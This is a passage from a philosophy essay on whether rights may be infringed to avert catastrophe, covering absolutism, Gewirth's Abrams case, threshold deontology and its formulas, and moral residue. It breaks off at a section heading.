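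This preserves most of the conclusions but changes the reason for them. A surgeon who secretly took something from a sleeping patient, caused no fear and left her better off overall would still seem to have wronged her, because he used her without asking. Nozick himself says that letting people cross boundaries for a price "embodies the use of persons as means". The argument from fear is also incomplete. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Mack asks whether there is any right against fear. Without one, it is unclear why my fear should limit what you may do.

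In emergencies, the choice between the two rules matters mainly for property. If a liability rule protects the grain that the billionaire hoards in a famine, and negotiation is hopeless, officials might take it and pay him without appealing to catastrophe. If a property rule protects it, they need either the catastrophe exception or some other limit on what he owns. On both views the immune woman's life is hers, because nothing the doctors could give her would make up for its loss.

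### The scientist and the child

Warren says in a footnote that it is all right to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not to torture an innocent child to save the world from Martian blackmailers. The stakes are the same in both cases, and Warren uses them to suggest that self-defence can justify much of what people invoke catastrophe to justify.

If the scientist is reaching for the button, he is a culpable aggressor and the case is easy, as it would be even if his machine could kill only one person. The judgment is less certain if he has only built the machine. If he built it to use it, his work was a planned step towards a wrong, and Nozick's principle allows others to stop him. If it might go off by accident, he is imposing a risk on everyone, and they may stop him for that reason. But he may have built it out of curiosity, with no intention of using it, and it may be perfectly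 safe unless someone presses the button. In that case, the possibility that he will change his mind does not make him liable to be killed, and people who kill him anyway are relying on the size of the disaster to justify it.

None of these complications applies to the child. She has built nothing and threatens nobody, and she isn't standing in front of the Martians, so, like the aggressor's child in Nozick's example, she is not a shield. Paying her afterwards would not stop the torture from infringing her right, because she never imposed a risk that others were entitled to stop on condition of payment. The threatened harm depends entirely on what the Martians decide to do. Many people would reject Warren's verdict that nobody may torture her if the whole world were at stake. If they are right, it can only be because saving the world is important enough to override a right that she still has.

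## The view that no catastrophe licenses an infringement

An absolutist agrees with Warren that nobody may torture the child, however many lives depend on it. Many people find this fanatical, but some common objections are to things absolutists don't believe, so the view needs to be stated exactly.

One act can fit many descriptions. If the operation kills the immune woman, the doctors have killed a patient, made a medicine and saved a hundred million people. *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints* (Nelson 2022) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Denyer's definition of absolutism, on which certain descriptions make every act that fits them wrong, whatever other descriptions also fit. If "killing an innocent person" is one of them, an operation that kills the woman is wrong even though it also saves a hundred million people.

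Nagel writes in *War and Massacre* (1972) that absolutism requires people to avoid murder at all costs, but not to prevent it at all costs. The absolutist's prohibitions are thus side constraints in Nozick's sense, and the absolutist answers no to his question of whether they may be infringed to avert catastrophe.

An agent can always obey side constraints, even in a disaster. Nagel points out that an absolute ban on *bringing about* an innocent person's death would be incoherent. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying patients will bring about a death whichever patient she treats, so such a ban would make all her options wrong. She can obey a ban on *killing*, because she doesn't kill the patient she leaves untreated. In the virus case, the doctors obey this ban by leaving the woman alone.

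This depends heavily on the distinction between the harm a person does to others and the harm that only follows from her choices. Catholic moral theologians draw it with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may sometimes knowingly cause a death as a side effect, but never as an end or a means. Nagel doubts that the doctrine is precise enough. Suppose an air force bombs a village of a hundred people because it believes that twenty are guerrillas. A critic says that it killed everybody as a means of killing the twenty. The air force replies that its means was to bomb the area where the guerrillas were, and that the other deaths were a side effect. Nagel prefers to leave the distinction unanalysed, and thinks that whoever bombs the village clearly slaughters the people in it. He is surely right about the village, but it is uncomfortable to let a hundred million lives depend on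 a distinction that nobody can define.

Absolutists also disagree about how much to forbid. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, argues that every moral right is absolute. Charles Fried, in *Heaven*, has a short list, which is easier to defend and includes torture, the judicial killing of the innocent and the abuse of children. Hart (1979), in *Utility and Rights*, complained that Nozick lumps together taking some of a man's income to relieve great suffering and taking one of his vital organs for the same purpose. Someone could think that the right to one's organs is absolute but the right to untaxed income is not. She would forbid the operation on the immune woman but let officials take the billionaire's grain.

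### Though the world perish

According to an old Latin maxim, people should do justice even if the world perishes. Immanuel Kant endorsed the maxim in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), but he translated it more mildly, to mean that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perish. He added that the world would not end because it had fewer bad people in it, so he didn't expect following the maxim to do much harm.

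Kant took a stricter view in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), in a passage on punishment that Fried quotes in part. He condemns anyone who looks for some advantage in sparing a criminal the punishment he deserves. He rejects the saying that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish, because he thinks human life on earth has no value once justice perishes. If that is right, a people who save themselves by injustice destroy the value of the lives they save.

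Fried has a modern version of Kant's claim. He concedes that torture or killing might save many people, but asks "what shall we survive as?", a question he admits is "not quite an argument". He says that if a physician kills an infirm patient and gives his organs to several others, they survive as cannibals. This seems exaggerated. Most of the hundred million would have had no part in the operation on the immune woman, and the children among them would live lives as valuable as anyone's. Kant's claim is easier to believe about a state that regularly makes such sacrifices than about one that made a single sacrifice in horror.

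Fried argues that constraints form a frame around people's aims. People may weigh goods and evils inside the frame, but torture falls outside it, because a torturer uses pain to destroy his victim's capacity to choose, which is what gives anyone's aims their value. This explains how a constraint differs from a very weighty consideration, but it doesn't show that the frame holds in every disaster. In *Right and Wrong* (1978), Fried wrote that it would be fanatical to insist on the ban on killing the innocent when killing one innocent person would save a nation. He now says, "I was wrong in 1978."

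The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe was a combative modern defender of absolutism. In 1956 she protested against Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, arguing that he had authorised mass murder at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two years later, in "Modern Moral Philosophy", she accused every well-known English moral philosopher since Henry Sidgwick of leaving no room for acts that are forbidden whatever the consequences. Nelson quotes the essay's best-known sentence, about anyone who thinks, in advance, that it is an open question whether to procure the judicial execution of the innocent. Anscombe says that such a person "shows a corrupt mind" and that she does not want to argue with him.

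That is a refusal to argue, but she had a reason for it. She thought the ban is strict so that neither hope nor fear of the consequences will tempt people to break it. She also suspected that philosophers who work through imaginary emergencies make people more willing to consent to similar acts in less desperate situations. Nagel, too, thinks officials go wrong as soon as they admit a massacre as an option, before they have weighed it. This is hard to fault as advice to officials. But a belief can be true even if it is dangerous to discuss, and a philosopher can ask whether the doctors may operate without proposing that they do so.

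Anscombe also needed a definition of murder that would keep "murder is always wrong" from being trivial. If "murder" only means impermissible killing, everybody already agrees with her, including those who defend Hiroshima. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, reconstructs her alternative definition, partly from unpublished papers. On this definition, a murderer causes a death, can be called to account for it, and has no exonerating answer. Her examples of exonerating answers include "he was sleepwalking", "he did not know it was poison" and "he was acting with legitimate authority". For the prohibition to be absolute, "he did it to prevent something worse" must not count as exonerating. Her definition doesn't rule it out, so she needs a further argument, which would have to be the argument for absolutism.

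Alan Donagan tried to supply one in *The Theory of Morality* (1977). He starts from St Paul's principle that one may not do evil so that good may come, and bases it on a Kantian duty to respect every human being as a rational creature. He defines the duty to help others as a duty to promote their good *by permissible means*. The doctors' duty to rescue a hundred million people therefore can't conflict with their duty not to kill the woman, because they were never obliged to rescue anyone by killing. But this argument works only if killing her is impermissible, and to show that, Donagan relies on the idea that killing her for other people's sake fails to respect her. Nozick relied on much the same idea at the fifth step of his argument, so a reader who wasn't persuaded by that step has little reason to be persuaded by Donagan.

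### The person one faces

Nagel, writing during the Vietnam War, tries to say what such respect consists in. His principle is that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. A soldier may fire at a man who is throwing grenades at him, because the shots are aimed at the danger the man presents. He may not machine-gun the man's wife and children nearby to distract the man, even if this would let the soldier capture him alive. Nagel says that would be Hiroshima on a smaller scale. The principle also covers small quarrels. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you may argue about the fare, but it is fighting dirty to mock his accent or flatten his tyres.

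Nagel connects this with what one could say to the victim. A rescuer who has to leave a man behind in a fire can say to him, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others." A torturer can't say the same kind of thing to a prisoner while pulling out his fingernails. Nagel recognizes that a utilitarian would be willing to say it and would expect a reasonable victim to see the point. He answers that treating someone horribly puts you in a special relation to him, which you may have to defend by citing features of that relation rather than benefits to the world at large. He says this suggestion needs much more development.

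The principle captures what is disturbing about the virus case. The doctors can tell the woman nothing about herself that makes it appropriate to cut her open, except that she would be useful. Professor Evil can be told that he is reaching for the button. But the man in the fire is a problem for the principle, because what the rescuer tells him is also about other people. Nagel accepts the rescuer's explanation and rejects the torturer's because the rescuer abandons his victim, while the torturer attacks his. So the principle depends on the distinction between doing and letting happen, and can't be the reason for drawing it.

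### Abrams and his mother

In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?*, Alan Gewirth (1981) tries to prove that at least one right is absolute. He uses Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right, and calls a right absolute if nothing could ever justify infringing it. The description of such a right may contain restrictions, such as "innocent persons", but it cannot mention disastrous consequences. Otherwise it would be too easy to make a right absolute, an objection Boaheng later raised against "bounded absolute" rights.

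Gewirth formalizes the usual argument for a catastrophe exception. In his notation, R means that somebody's right is respected, D that a disaster occurs, and O that something ought to be the case.

1. If R, then D.
2. O(not-D).
3. Therefore O(not-R).

He answers that one can argue just as validly in the opposite direction. Let E be an unspeakable evil, such as a son torturing his mother to death.

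1. If not-R, then E.
2. O(not-E).
3. Therefore O(R).

In the first argument, respecting the right causes the disaster, whereas in the second, the evil is the torture, which is the infringement itself rather than a result of it. Still, if both second premises hold without exception, the son ought to respect his mother's right and also ought not to. At least one of those premises must therefore have exceptions, unless moral requirements can contradict each other, and the form of the arguments doesn't show which.

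Gewirth describes a group of extremists who have acquired nuclear weapons. They kidnap a leading scientist, show him the weapons and release him to confirm that they are real. Then they announce that they will destroy a distant city unless Abrams, a young lawyer who lives there, publicly tortures his mother to death. They have already murdered several prominent residents, so the threat is credible. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse.

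Gewirth takes seriously the other residents' complaint that they have rights to life too, and that Abrams is using their deaths as a means to his own moral purity. He considers three familiar defences and finds each inadequate as it stands. Abrams might say that he doesn't *intend* their deaths, but manufacturers who put carcinogens in food don't intend deaths either, and they are responsible for them. He might say that he only *lets* the residents die, but a man who won't throw a rope to somebody drowning is also to blame. Or he might say that he owes his mother respect, which matters more than avoiding bad consequences, but it is unclear how he respects thousands of people by letting them die when he could have saved them.

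Gewirth thinks the *principle of the intervening action* saves the defence. Suppose A does or omits something and C suffers harm as a result. A is not morally responsible for the harm if another person, B, acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's example is Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations. By the principle, those who attacked the demonstrators were responsible. In the same way, the terrorists are responsible for the deaths in the city, because nobody dies there unless they act. Abrams is justified in refusing and has violated nobody's rights, though the deaths remain unjustified.

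Gewirth wants Abrams to take the threat seriously. The kind of absolutist he favours, whom he calls a *concrete absolutist*, will negotiate, publicise the terrorists' grievances and help search for the bomb. He will also remember that people who make such threats may not keep their word. But these considerations matter only because the case is uncertain. *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of course notes from Pomona College, concludes that Abrams should still refuse the terrorists' demand if every alternative fails. This does not depend on the victim being his mother, because Gewirth extends the right to all innocent persons, who may never be made "the intended victims of a homicidal project".

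Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle by changing the demand. Suppose the terrorists want Abrams only to break a minor promise. Gewirth says it would obviously be right to break an unimportant promise to save hostages. Yet if Abrams refused, the terrorists' action would still come between his refusal and the deaths, so under the principle he would bear no responsibility for them. Now suppose Abrams gives in to the original demand and tortures his mother. His act then comes between the threat and her death, so the terrorists who forced the choice on him seem not to be responsible for her death.

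A defender could weaken the principle and say that the intervening wrongdoer bears most of the blame. That seems true, but it does not settle what Abrams should do. People who pay a ransom are not to blame for the kidnapping, but they may still have been obliged to pay.

### When nobody else intervenes

The virus case has no terrorists, so if the doctors respect the woman's refusal, no other person acts between their decision and a hundred million deaths. The principle then gives no answer, as Pomona College's notes on a similar case point out. This is a problem for Gewirth because he has already rejected the other defences in their simple form. He said that people have a duty to prevent deaths when they can do so "at no comparable cost", and that this duty would make Abrams responsible if the terrorists' action did not relieve him. By the same reasoning, the doctors are responsible for the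 hundred million deaths.

He could reply that killing the woman *is* a comparable cost, so the doctors have no duty to save anyone in that way. But torturing a mother to death is a comparable cost too. Either the reply works for both the doctors and Abrams, who then never needed the principle of the intervening action, or it works for neither and the doctors have no defence.

Gewirth has one more argument, which applies to viruses as well as terrorists. He says that nobody can justifiably protect rights by violating another right that is at least equally important. Each of the hundred million has a right to life no weightier than the woman's, and a catastrophe is only their losses taken together. No single person suffers the total or holds a right against it. But Gewirth defines a violation as an unjustified infringement, so the argument is trivial as he words it. To avoid this, he has to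 claim that one may not *infringe* an equally important right, however many others this would protect. This claim denies aggregation, the adding up of different people's losses, and people who accept a catastrophe exception reject it. Gewirth argues for it less than for the rest of his case, although it is the part that still applies when the threat is a virus.

### Blackmail and clean hands

Denyer illustrates the most familiar objection with a case in which somebody threatens to dismember a dozen babies unless you dismember one. The absolutist refuses, and would still refuse if the dozen became a thousand or a million. Millions of people could therefore die because of a blackmailer's threat or an accident, while the one person who could save them stands by.

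Philippa Foot, whom Gewirth quotes, pointed out that the alternative also gives blackmailers power. If Abrams has a duty to kill his mother, then anyone who wants us to do something wrong need only threaten to do something worse. A person known to refuse such bargains is a poor target for them, which is a sound reason to refuse blackmailers. But this reason is about consequences, and it doesn't apply to a virus, which spreads regardless of what people are known to believe.

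Nozick had already asked whether it is irrational to refuse to commit one wrong that would prevent many. Denyer answers that utilitarians refuse this too. He imagines a dozen neighbours who potter in their gardens, each producing 10 units of happiness when they could produce 11. A utilitarian could cut the number of people who fail to do their best from twelve to one by tying up the neighbours, because breathing is the best that someone bound and gagged can do. The one remaining failure would be the utilitarian's own, and no utilitarian would commit it to prevent the other twelve.

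Nelson sympathises with absolutism but thinks that this argument fails. A utilitarian wants the best future world, and her neighbours' behaviour is part of it. A weekend with twelve people tied up is clearly worse, and she never wanted to minimise failures for their own sake. An absolutist, by contrast, does think the dismemberment of babies is terrible in itself, yet still lets twelve happen instead of one. Nelson suggests a simpler reply, that people can value human life by honouring it as well as by producing as much of it as possible, and that a theory should be no simpler than the facts allow. This shows that absolutism is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the absolutist is right about the million.

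Truman's defenders could also make a more personal charge, that a president should not put his own moral purity above the lives of others. Nagel finds two confusions in this. The wish to stay pure can't be the basic reason against murder, because murder can stain a person only if there is already something wrong with it. And no one could be justified in sacrificing his moral integrity, because if the act were justified, he would keep his integrity by doing it. Every theory that distinguishes right from wrong, including utilitarianism, also requires people to do what will keep them in the right.

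This answers the charge of self-indulgence well, but the people in the threatened city can object on other grounds. They can accept that Abrams is thinking only of his mother and still ask why what he owes her takes priority over what he owes all of them.

### Wrong, or better treated as wrong

Many people who say that nobody may ever torture or kill the innocent mean only that it is better if everyone *treats* these acts as ruled out. Fried finds this weaker claim in the debate over torture. Henry Shue concluded that torture for information might be justified in theory, but that the conditions would almost never hold in practice. Richard Posner would ban it outright and make unacknowledged exceptions. *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR*, which concerns the ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights, notes that it is difficult to base an absolute right on utility, because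 one can always imagine a situation extreme enough for torture to look like the better choice.

A utilitarian can reply that officials who know of an exception will use it too often and too early. That may well justify a law without exceptions, and even an upbringing that leaves people unable to contemplate murder, but it doesn't show that an official who broke the law in a true emergency would act wrongly. Fried makes the stronger claim that torture would be wrong even if allowing it once led to no further abuse and averted disaster.

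The two beliefs differ in a case where the doctors could operate in complete secrecy, with no effect on anyone's later conduct. An absolutist would still object to the operation, but someone who cares only about the policy would not. A person could also believe that the doctors may operate and still want every medical student to learn that doctors never do such things.

### No innocent course

Nagel is not a pure absolutist. He calls his defence "somewhat qualified", and allows that when the reasons for violence are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain" it may become impossible to hold to the prohibition. One may then have no choice but to do something terrible, though he writes that even then it "does not become all right."

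Nagel compares this dilemma to that of a man who has become engaged to two women and must wrong at least one of them. The man's case isn't very disturbing because he is at fault. But Nagel suggests that the world, or someone else's wickedness, could leave a blameless person unable to avoid doing wrong. The claim that an act and its omission would both be wrong is self-consistent and conflicts only with the further principle that people can always do what they ought to do. Nagel thinks it naive to assume that every moral problem has a solution.

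If Nagel is right, the doctors wrong the woman by operating, and they may also do wrong by not operating. A catastrophe exception would make the operation permissible, even if the doctors owed her family a great deal afterwards. Nagel gives them no such permission and doesn't tell them which wrong to choose, but they still have to decide before the virus spreads. If they ask which course is less bad, and the number of deaths helps determine the answer, they are already weighing the woman's right against the catastrophe.

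## Threshold deontology: how the exception is built

Deontology is the family of moral theories, including absolutism, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists, often called moderate deontologists, think the doctors may weigh the immune woman's right against the number of deaths, and so may operate, only if that number is large enough. Below that threshold, her right forbids the operation even though fewer people would die if the doctors operated.

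The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates threshold deontology with torture. If the threshold lies between two and a thousand lives, A may not torture B to save two other people, but he may do so to save a thousand. The article lists six ways for a deontologist to deal with catastrophes and finds only two very plausible, absolutism and threshold deontology.

Threshold deontologists usually set the threshold very high. In *Placing Blame*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore discusses Israeli security interrogators and says that almost none of their real decisions, and perhaps none, would reach the threshold for torturing an innocent person. Below that threshold, his ban is as strict as an absolutist's, so a threshold deontologist and an absolutist could agree about what to do in every situation they actually face.

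### One threshold or many

The simple version of the theory, in which one fixed amount of averted harm lifts every constraint, is hard to believe. If the amount is a thousand lives, nobody may tell a lie to save nine hundred people. If it is low enough to permit a lie that would save five, it also permits a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five.

The sliding-scale version avoids this by raising the threshold with the seriousness of the wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The philosopher Samantha Brennan makes a similar comparison in "Thresholds for Rights" (1995). Much less has to be at stake to justify punching a person in the nose than to justify killing him, and she concludes that the more serious a right is, the more it takes to justify infringing it.

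Her principle would be empty if "serious" just meant "hard to override", so it needs a measure of seriousness that doesn't depend on the threshold. One such measure is how much the holder stands to lose, which explains the cases of the nose and the killing. But it can't be the whole measure. Someone who dies as a side effect of a bombing loses as much as someone whom doctors kill for his organs, and many deontologists think killing for organs is the graver wrong.

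Brennan also thinks that options have thresholds. An option is a permission not to do what would be best, such as keeping a kidney that a stranger needs. She holds that it takes more good to justify infringing a right than to outweigh an option, even when both protect the same thing. In the virus case, this would mean that for some disasters the woman ought to volunteer, but it would still be wrong for the doctors to force her. That seems right, and it weakens Mack's argument that whatever supports her freedom to refuse equally supports a ban on overriding her refusal, because the freedom and the ban may have different thresholds.

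Judith Jarvis Thomson restricts what can count towards a threshold. Under her High-Threshold Thesis, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), a stringent right gives way only to a large good, and small benefits to different people do not add up to a large good. Without some such restriction, enough trivial gains could reach any threshold, and a simple sum might favour killing one man to spare a billion people a mild headache each.

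The restriction doesn't protect the immune woman, because it covers only small benefits and each of the hundred million stands to lose their life. If it covered all benefits, it would protect her, because somebody would have to gain much more from the operation than she would lose, and no one would gain that much. The theory would then imply, as Gewirth holds, that no number of equally important rights can justify infringing hers. So anyone who wants both Thomson's restriction and a catastrophe exception has to let large losses add up across people but not small ones.

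### What happens at the top of the dam

Moore compares a threshold to a dam, an image he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Water rising behind the dam does not get past it until it reaches the top. Similarly, the good an act would do does not make the act permissible until there is enough of it.

The dam metaphor doesn't specify whether the dam gives way or the water spills over once the threshold is passed. Suppose that the threshold for killing one person is 1,000 lives and that killing her would save 1,001. If the dam gives way, all 1,001 lives count in favour of killing her, and what to do depends only on the consequences. If the water spills over, only the one life above the threshold counts, so the case for killing her is no stronger than an ordinary case for saving one life.

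The difference matters when the rescuer would have to make a sacrifice himself. Most people think that nobody has to give up both legs to save one stranger, but that somebody might have to do so to save a thousand. If the constraint collapses entirely at the threshold, one additional life could turn the rescuer's duty not to kill into a duty to kill, even if he would lose his legs. If only the lives above the threshold count, he may kill at 1,001 but has to do so only at some much higher number. The second result is more believable because the pressure to infringe a right builds gradually.

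It also matters after the doctors have operated on the immune woman. Suppose they then find that killing a second immune patient would save five more people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article says it is uncertain how one should reason above the threshold. One candidate is to calculate "at the margin on straight consequentialist grounds", in which case the doctors should kill the second patient, because five deaths are worse than one. But this is the surgeon's case again, and having killed one person gives the doctors no reason to protect the next one less. Another candidate is to keep giving extra weight to the harm that the agent does herself. A defender of thresholds could also say that each person has her own threshold, and that the harm averted by killing her must reach it.

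### Thresholds as formulas

In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina say they think moderate deontology fits most people's moral judgments, and the law, better than standard economic analysis does, but lacks rigour. They therefore propose mathematical "threshold functions" to determine whether an act or rule that infringes a constraint is permissible, and they apply the method to subjects from counter-terrorism to contract law.

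Anyone who writes such a function has to decide which benefits to count. Money could count towards breaking a contract and yet never count towards killing someone. The function also has to fix how the threshold grows as the harm grows. For killings, let h be the number of innocent people whom an act would kill, and let B be the number it would save. A simple rule permits the act only if

B ≥ K + m × h,

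where K is a fixed amount and m is a rate for each person killed. If m is 1, the rule is *additive*, and the act has to save a fixed surplus of K lives beyond those it takes. If K is 0, the rule is *multiplicative*, and the act has to save m lives for every life it takes. A *combined* rule has both a fixed amount and a rate above 1.

The numbers in this table are invented. They make all three rules agree that killing one person requires saving 1,000.

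| Innocent people killed | Additive rule (K = 999, m = 1) | Multiplicative rule (K = 0, m = 1,000) | Combined rule (K = 900, m = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 saved | 1,000 saved | 1,000 saved |
| 10 | 1,009 saved | 10,000 saved | 1,900 saved |
| 10,000 | 10,999 saved | 10,000,000 saved | 1,000,900 saved |

Under the additive rule, each victim has less protection the more victims there are. A general may kill 10,000 civilians to save 10,999 other people, which is close to what a utilitarian would allow. The rule also makes killings easier to justify when they are combined into one act. Ten separate killings would each have to save 1,000 people, or 10,000 in all, while one explosion that killed the same ten victims would have to save only 1,009. It is hard to see why a person's right should weaken because somebody plans to kill nine others with her.

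The multiplicative rule has neither fault, but it goes wrong at the largest scale. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, a review of Zamir and Medina's book, supposes that killing ten innocent people is permissible only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He then imagines an atomic bomb that would kill ten million innocent people and save the human race, which he puts at seven billion. At the same ratio, the bomb would have to save ten billion people, more than exist, so the rule would forbid using it even though everyone would otherwise die.

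With that ratio and that population, no act that killed more than about seven million people could save enough others to be permissible. The rule would allow exceptions in moderate disasters but none in the very worst ones, which is the reverse of what a catastrophe exception is meant to do.

Wonnell concludes that the two cases are morally separate and that no linear rule can deal with both. His two verdicts don't strictly show this, because a combined rule with K at 4,000 and m at 600 would fit them. It would require saving 10,000 lives to justify killing ten people and just over six billion to justify killing ten million, so it would permit the bomb. But nobody would pick those values except to obtain those verdicts, and another pair of cases might need different ones. The extinction of humanity may also be bad in ways that a count of deaths leaves out, in which case no rule based only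 on the numbers killed and saved would be enough.

Wonnell also questions whether a formula fits the experience of following a rule. People who are committed to not killing the innocent don't normally check whether the total has reached the required figure each time the thought arises. He also worries that politicians would have considerable freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and where it gives way, and could use it to reach the answer they wanted. With a formula, they would at least have to state their numbers, which other people could then attack. But the numbers may also make a guess about the value of a right look precise.

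### What a permissible infringement leaves behind

In a well-known example from 1978, the philosopher Joel Feinberg describes a hiker caught in a blizzard in the mountains. The hiker breaks into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks that he may do this and that he should repay the owner.

The hiker's debt is an example of moral residue. Thomson takes such debts as evidence that a right can survive a permissible infringement, because if the owner's right had lapsed when the storm began, it would be unclear why the hiker owed the owner anything.

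Schauer, in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, explains residue by distinguishing what a person has an obligation to do from what he should do all things considered. A man promises to come to a party, and then his mother falls gravely ill and asks for him. He should go to her, but he still has an obligation to his host. If he is a celebrity whom the other guests were hoping to meet, perhaps he should pay for a second party and attend that one.

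The law applies this reasoning to property and to almost nothing else. A government that takes land for a highway has to pay the landowner, even though it was right to take the land. If the police can't control a hostile crowd that is about to riot, they may silence a speaker who has done nothing wrong, and she gets no compensation. Schauer's most telling example is the American internment of citizens and legal residents during the Second World War. The government compensated the internees only long afterwards, when it admitted that the internment had been wrong. At the time, he writes, even people who believed it was justified never suggested that the government owed the internees anything for their forced sacrifice.

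Schauer sees two possible responses and does not choose between them. Governments could compensate people much more often, or philosophers could change their account of what a right is. A criminal defendant has a right not to be imprisoned without proof beyond reasonable doubt, rather than a right to go free. Perhaps a speaker similarly has a right not to be stopped without an especially strong justification. On that account, when the police have such a justification, the speaker has received everything her right entitled her to, so there is no residue.

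This "heightened justification" account describes American constitutional practice fairly well, but it is hard to accept for the immune woman. She would have a right only not to be killed without an exceptionally good reason, and saving a hundred million people would presumably be one. The doctors could then cut her open against her will without denying her anything she had a right to. The account also has trouble with the cabin owner, as Schauer partly admits when he says it fits less well with payment for land.

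Alec Walen, a philosopher of law, rejects the idea of a right that people may permissibly infringe. In *On Permissible Killing*, an interview with Marshall, he calls this idea the "infringement model" and says that permissibly wronging someone is an obscure notion. He thinks a permissible act should wrong nobody and violate nobody's rights. He prefers to start with claims, which vary in strength and can conflict. Rights are what remains after weighing all the claims on an agent. On this view, the cabin owner would have a claim to his furniture but, in the storm, no right that the hiker leave it alone.

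Walen can still explain why the hiker owes the owner compensation. On his account, compensation normally depends on whether an agent has shifted one person's burden onto another, and the hiker has shifted part of the storm's burden onto the owner. If that is correct, the debt doesn't prove that a right survived, so Thomson's evidence is weaker than it looks.

Walen also finds it absurd that a slight difference in a person's responsibility could greatly change how many lives must be at stake before she may be killed. Suppose a rescuer may kill a bystander only to save 1,000 people, but may kill someone who has forfeited her right in order to save one. Whether she has forfeited it may depend on something as slight as whether she could have foreseen that her car would go out of control. This objection counts against a theory on which people have either full protection or none. A threshold could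 instead fall gradually as a person's responsibility for the danger rose, much as Nozick's limit on defensive force rises with the attacker's responsibility.

Walen's general objection does not apply to catastrophes. He holds that people have a right not to be killed as a means of saving others, unless they have waived or forfeited the underlying claim, and he makes an exception for cases in which respecting the right would be disastrous. He sets these cases aside as "very marginal", but he says that there is no rightful wronging outside them, which suggests that there is some within them. He would apparently describe the operation on the immune woman in Thomson's terms, as a permissible act that wrongs her. If the notion of rightful wronging makes sense in that case, it can't be too obscure to use for the cabin.

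### Why a deontologist would want a threshold

Moral residue helps explain how a constraint could still matter after someone permissibly infringes it, but not why a believer in constraints should permit the infringement. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, objects to the obvious explanation that people's welfare matters as well as their dignity, and that enough welfare outweighs dignity. She thinks this makes deontology too much like the ordinary weighing of good and bad results, and argues that it also gets the residue wrong. If welfare and dignity were on a par, someone who refused to murder one person to save two others should feel something close to remorse over the two deaths. Sadness would be appropriate, but he isn't responsible for the deaths in the way remorse implies.

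Johnson therefore tries to derive the threshold from dignity alone. In her main example, a bomb is about to kill 10,001 people. Janik can stop it only by removing a detonator that somebody has put inside an innocent bystander, and removing it will kill the bystander. Respect for persons forbids certain ways of treating them, but anyone could obey most of those prohibitions just by avoiding other people. Johnson thinks that respect also requires *acknowledgment*, which means taking people into account when making a choice that will affect them.

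An absolutist can answer that he does think about the 10,001 and will grieve for them when he lets them die. Johnson finds this insincere, because once the absolutist sees that saving them would infringe a constraint, nothing about them, including their number, could change his decision. She holds that people truly figure in someone's deliberations only if they would change the outcome in some situation. The threshold is still high, because harming a person disrespects her much more than allowing her to be harmed, so a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five.

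She puts the same point in terms of two kinds of status. Frances Kamm calls a person more *inviolable* the more circumstances in which others may not harm her. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a person more *unignorable* the more circumstances in which others may not allow harm to come to her. A threshold makes everyone a little less inviolable and a little more unignorable. This is an attractive way to think about the virus case because the immune woman has both kinds of status. If someone else had been the only source of the treatment, she would have been among the people the doctors could not ignore.

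Absolutists have a good reply to the charge of insincerity. Because the 10,001 are in danger, an absolutist in Janik's position will look for another way to disarm the bomb and may risk his own life to do it, which he would not do if the building were empty. Johnson needs the further claim that they must be able to change his decision about *killing*, which the absolutist denies. Her argument also relies on aggregation. No single person among the 10,001 has more at stake than the bystander, so they can change Janik's decision only if their losses add up.

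The argument is more effective against a deontologist who agrees that numbers matter when no constraint is involved, and who would therefore steer a lifeboat towards five swimmers rather than one. She has to explain why the number of people in danger matters in the lifeboat case but should count for nothing against a constraint, even when that number is a hundred million.

Johnson also responds to the legal theorist Larry Alexander's complaint that thresholds turn people into "expendable resources" once the numbers are high enough. Nozick makes much the same complaint with his comparison to a tool lent on conditions. Johnson replies by comparing Janik with Claudia, a rich woman who gives a million dollars to a charity, saving 10,000 people. Claudia may be delighted with what she has done, but if Janik killed the bystander with the same delight, for the same net gain in lives, we would think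 something was badly wrong with him.

According to Johnson, Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze. Regret is too weak, since anyone who hears about the case can regret it. Ordinary remorse would imply that he should have acted otherwise. Tragic-remorse combines guilt and anguish with the knowledge that the act was necessary, and it may lead him to make reparations or create a memorial to the person he killed. De Wijze thinks the emotion acknowledges a wrong act, while Johnson denies that Janik acted wrongly and suspects that their dispute is mostly verbal.

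This distinguishes the bystander from a tool, because nobody needs to feel remorse about using a hammer. But Johnson says tragic-remorse has no effect on which act Janik should choose, so the difference may seem slight to the bystander. Schauer objects to theories that find the residue only in remorse or regret, because they concentrate on the person who infringes the right and neglect the victim. The doctors' anguish would do nothing for the immune woman, but an apology and a pension might help her family, and a threshold deontologist who takes residue seriously should probably insist on both.

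Johnson doesn't derive a number from her account. She relies on people's considered judgments about cases to locate the threshold, which will not satisfy critics who think any such number is arbitrary.

### Thresholds that vary with the agent

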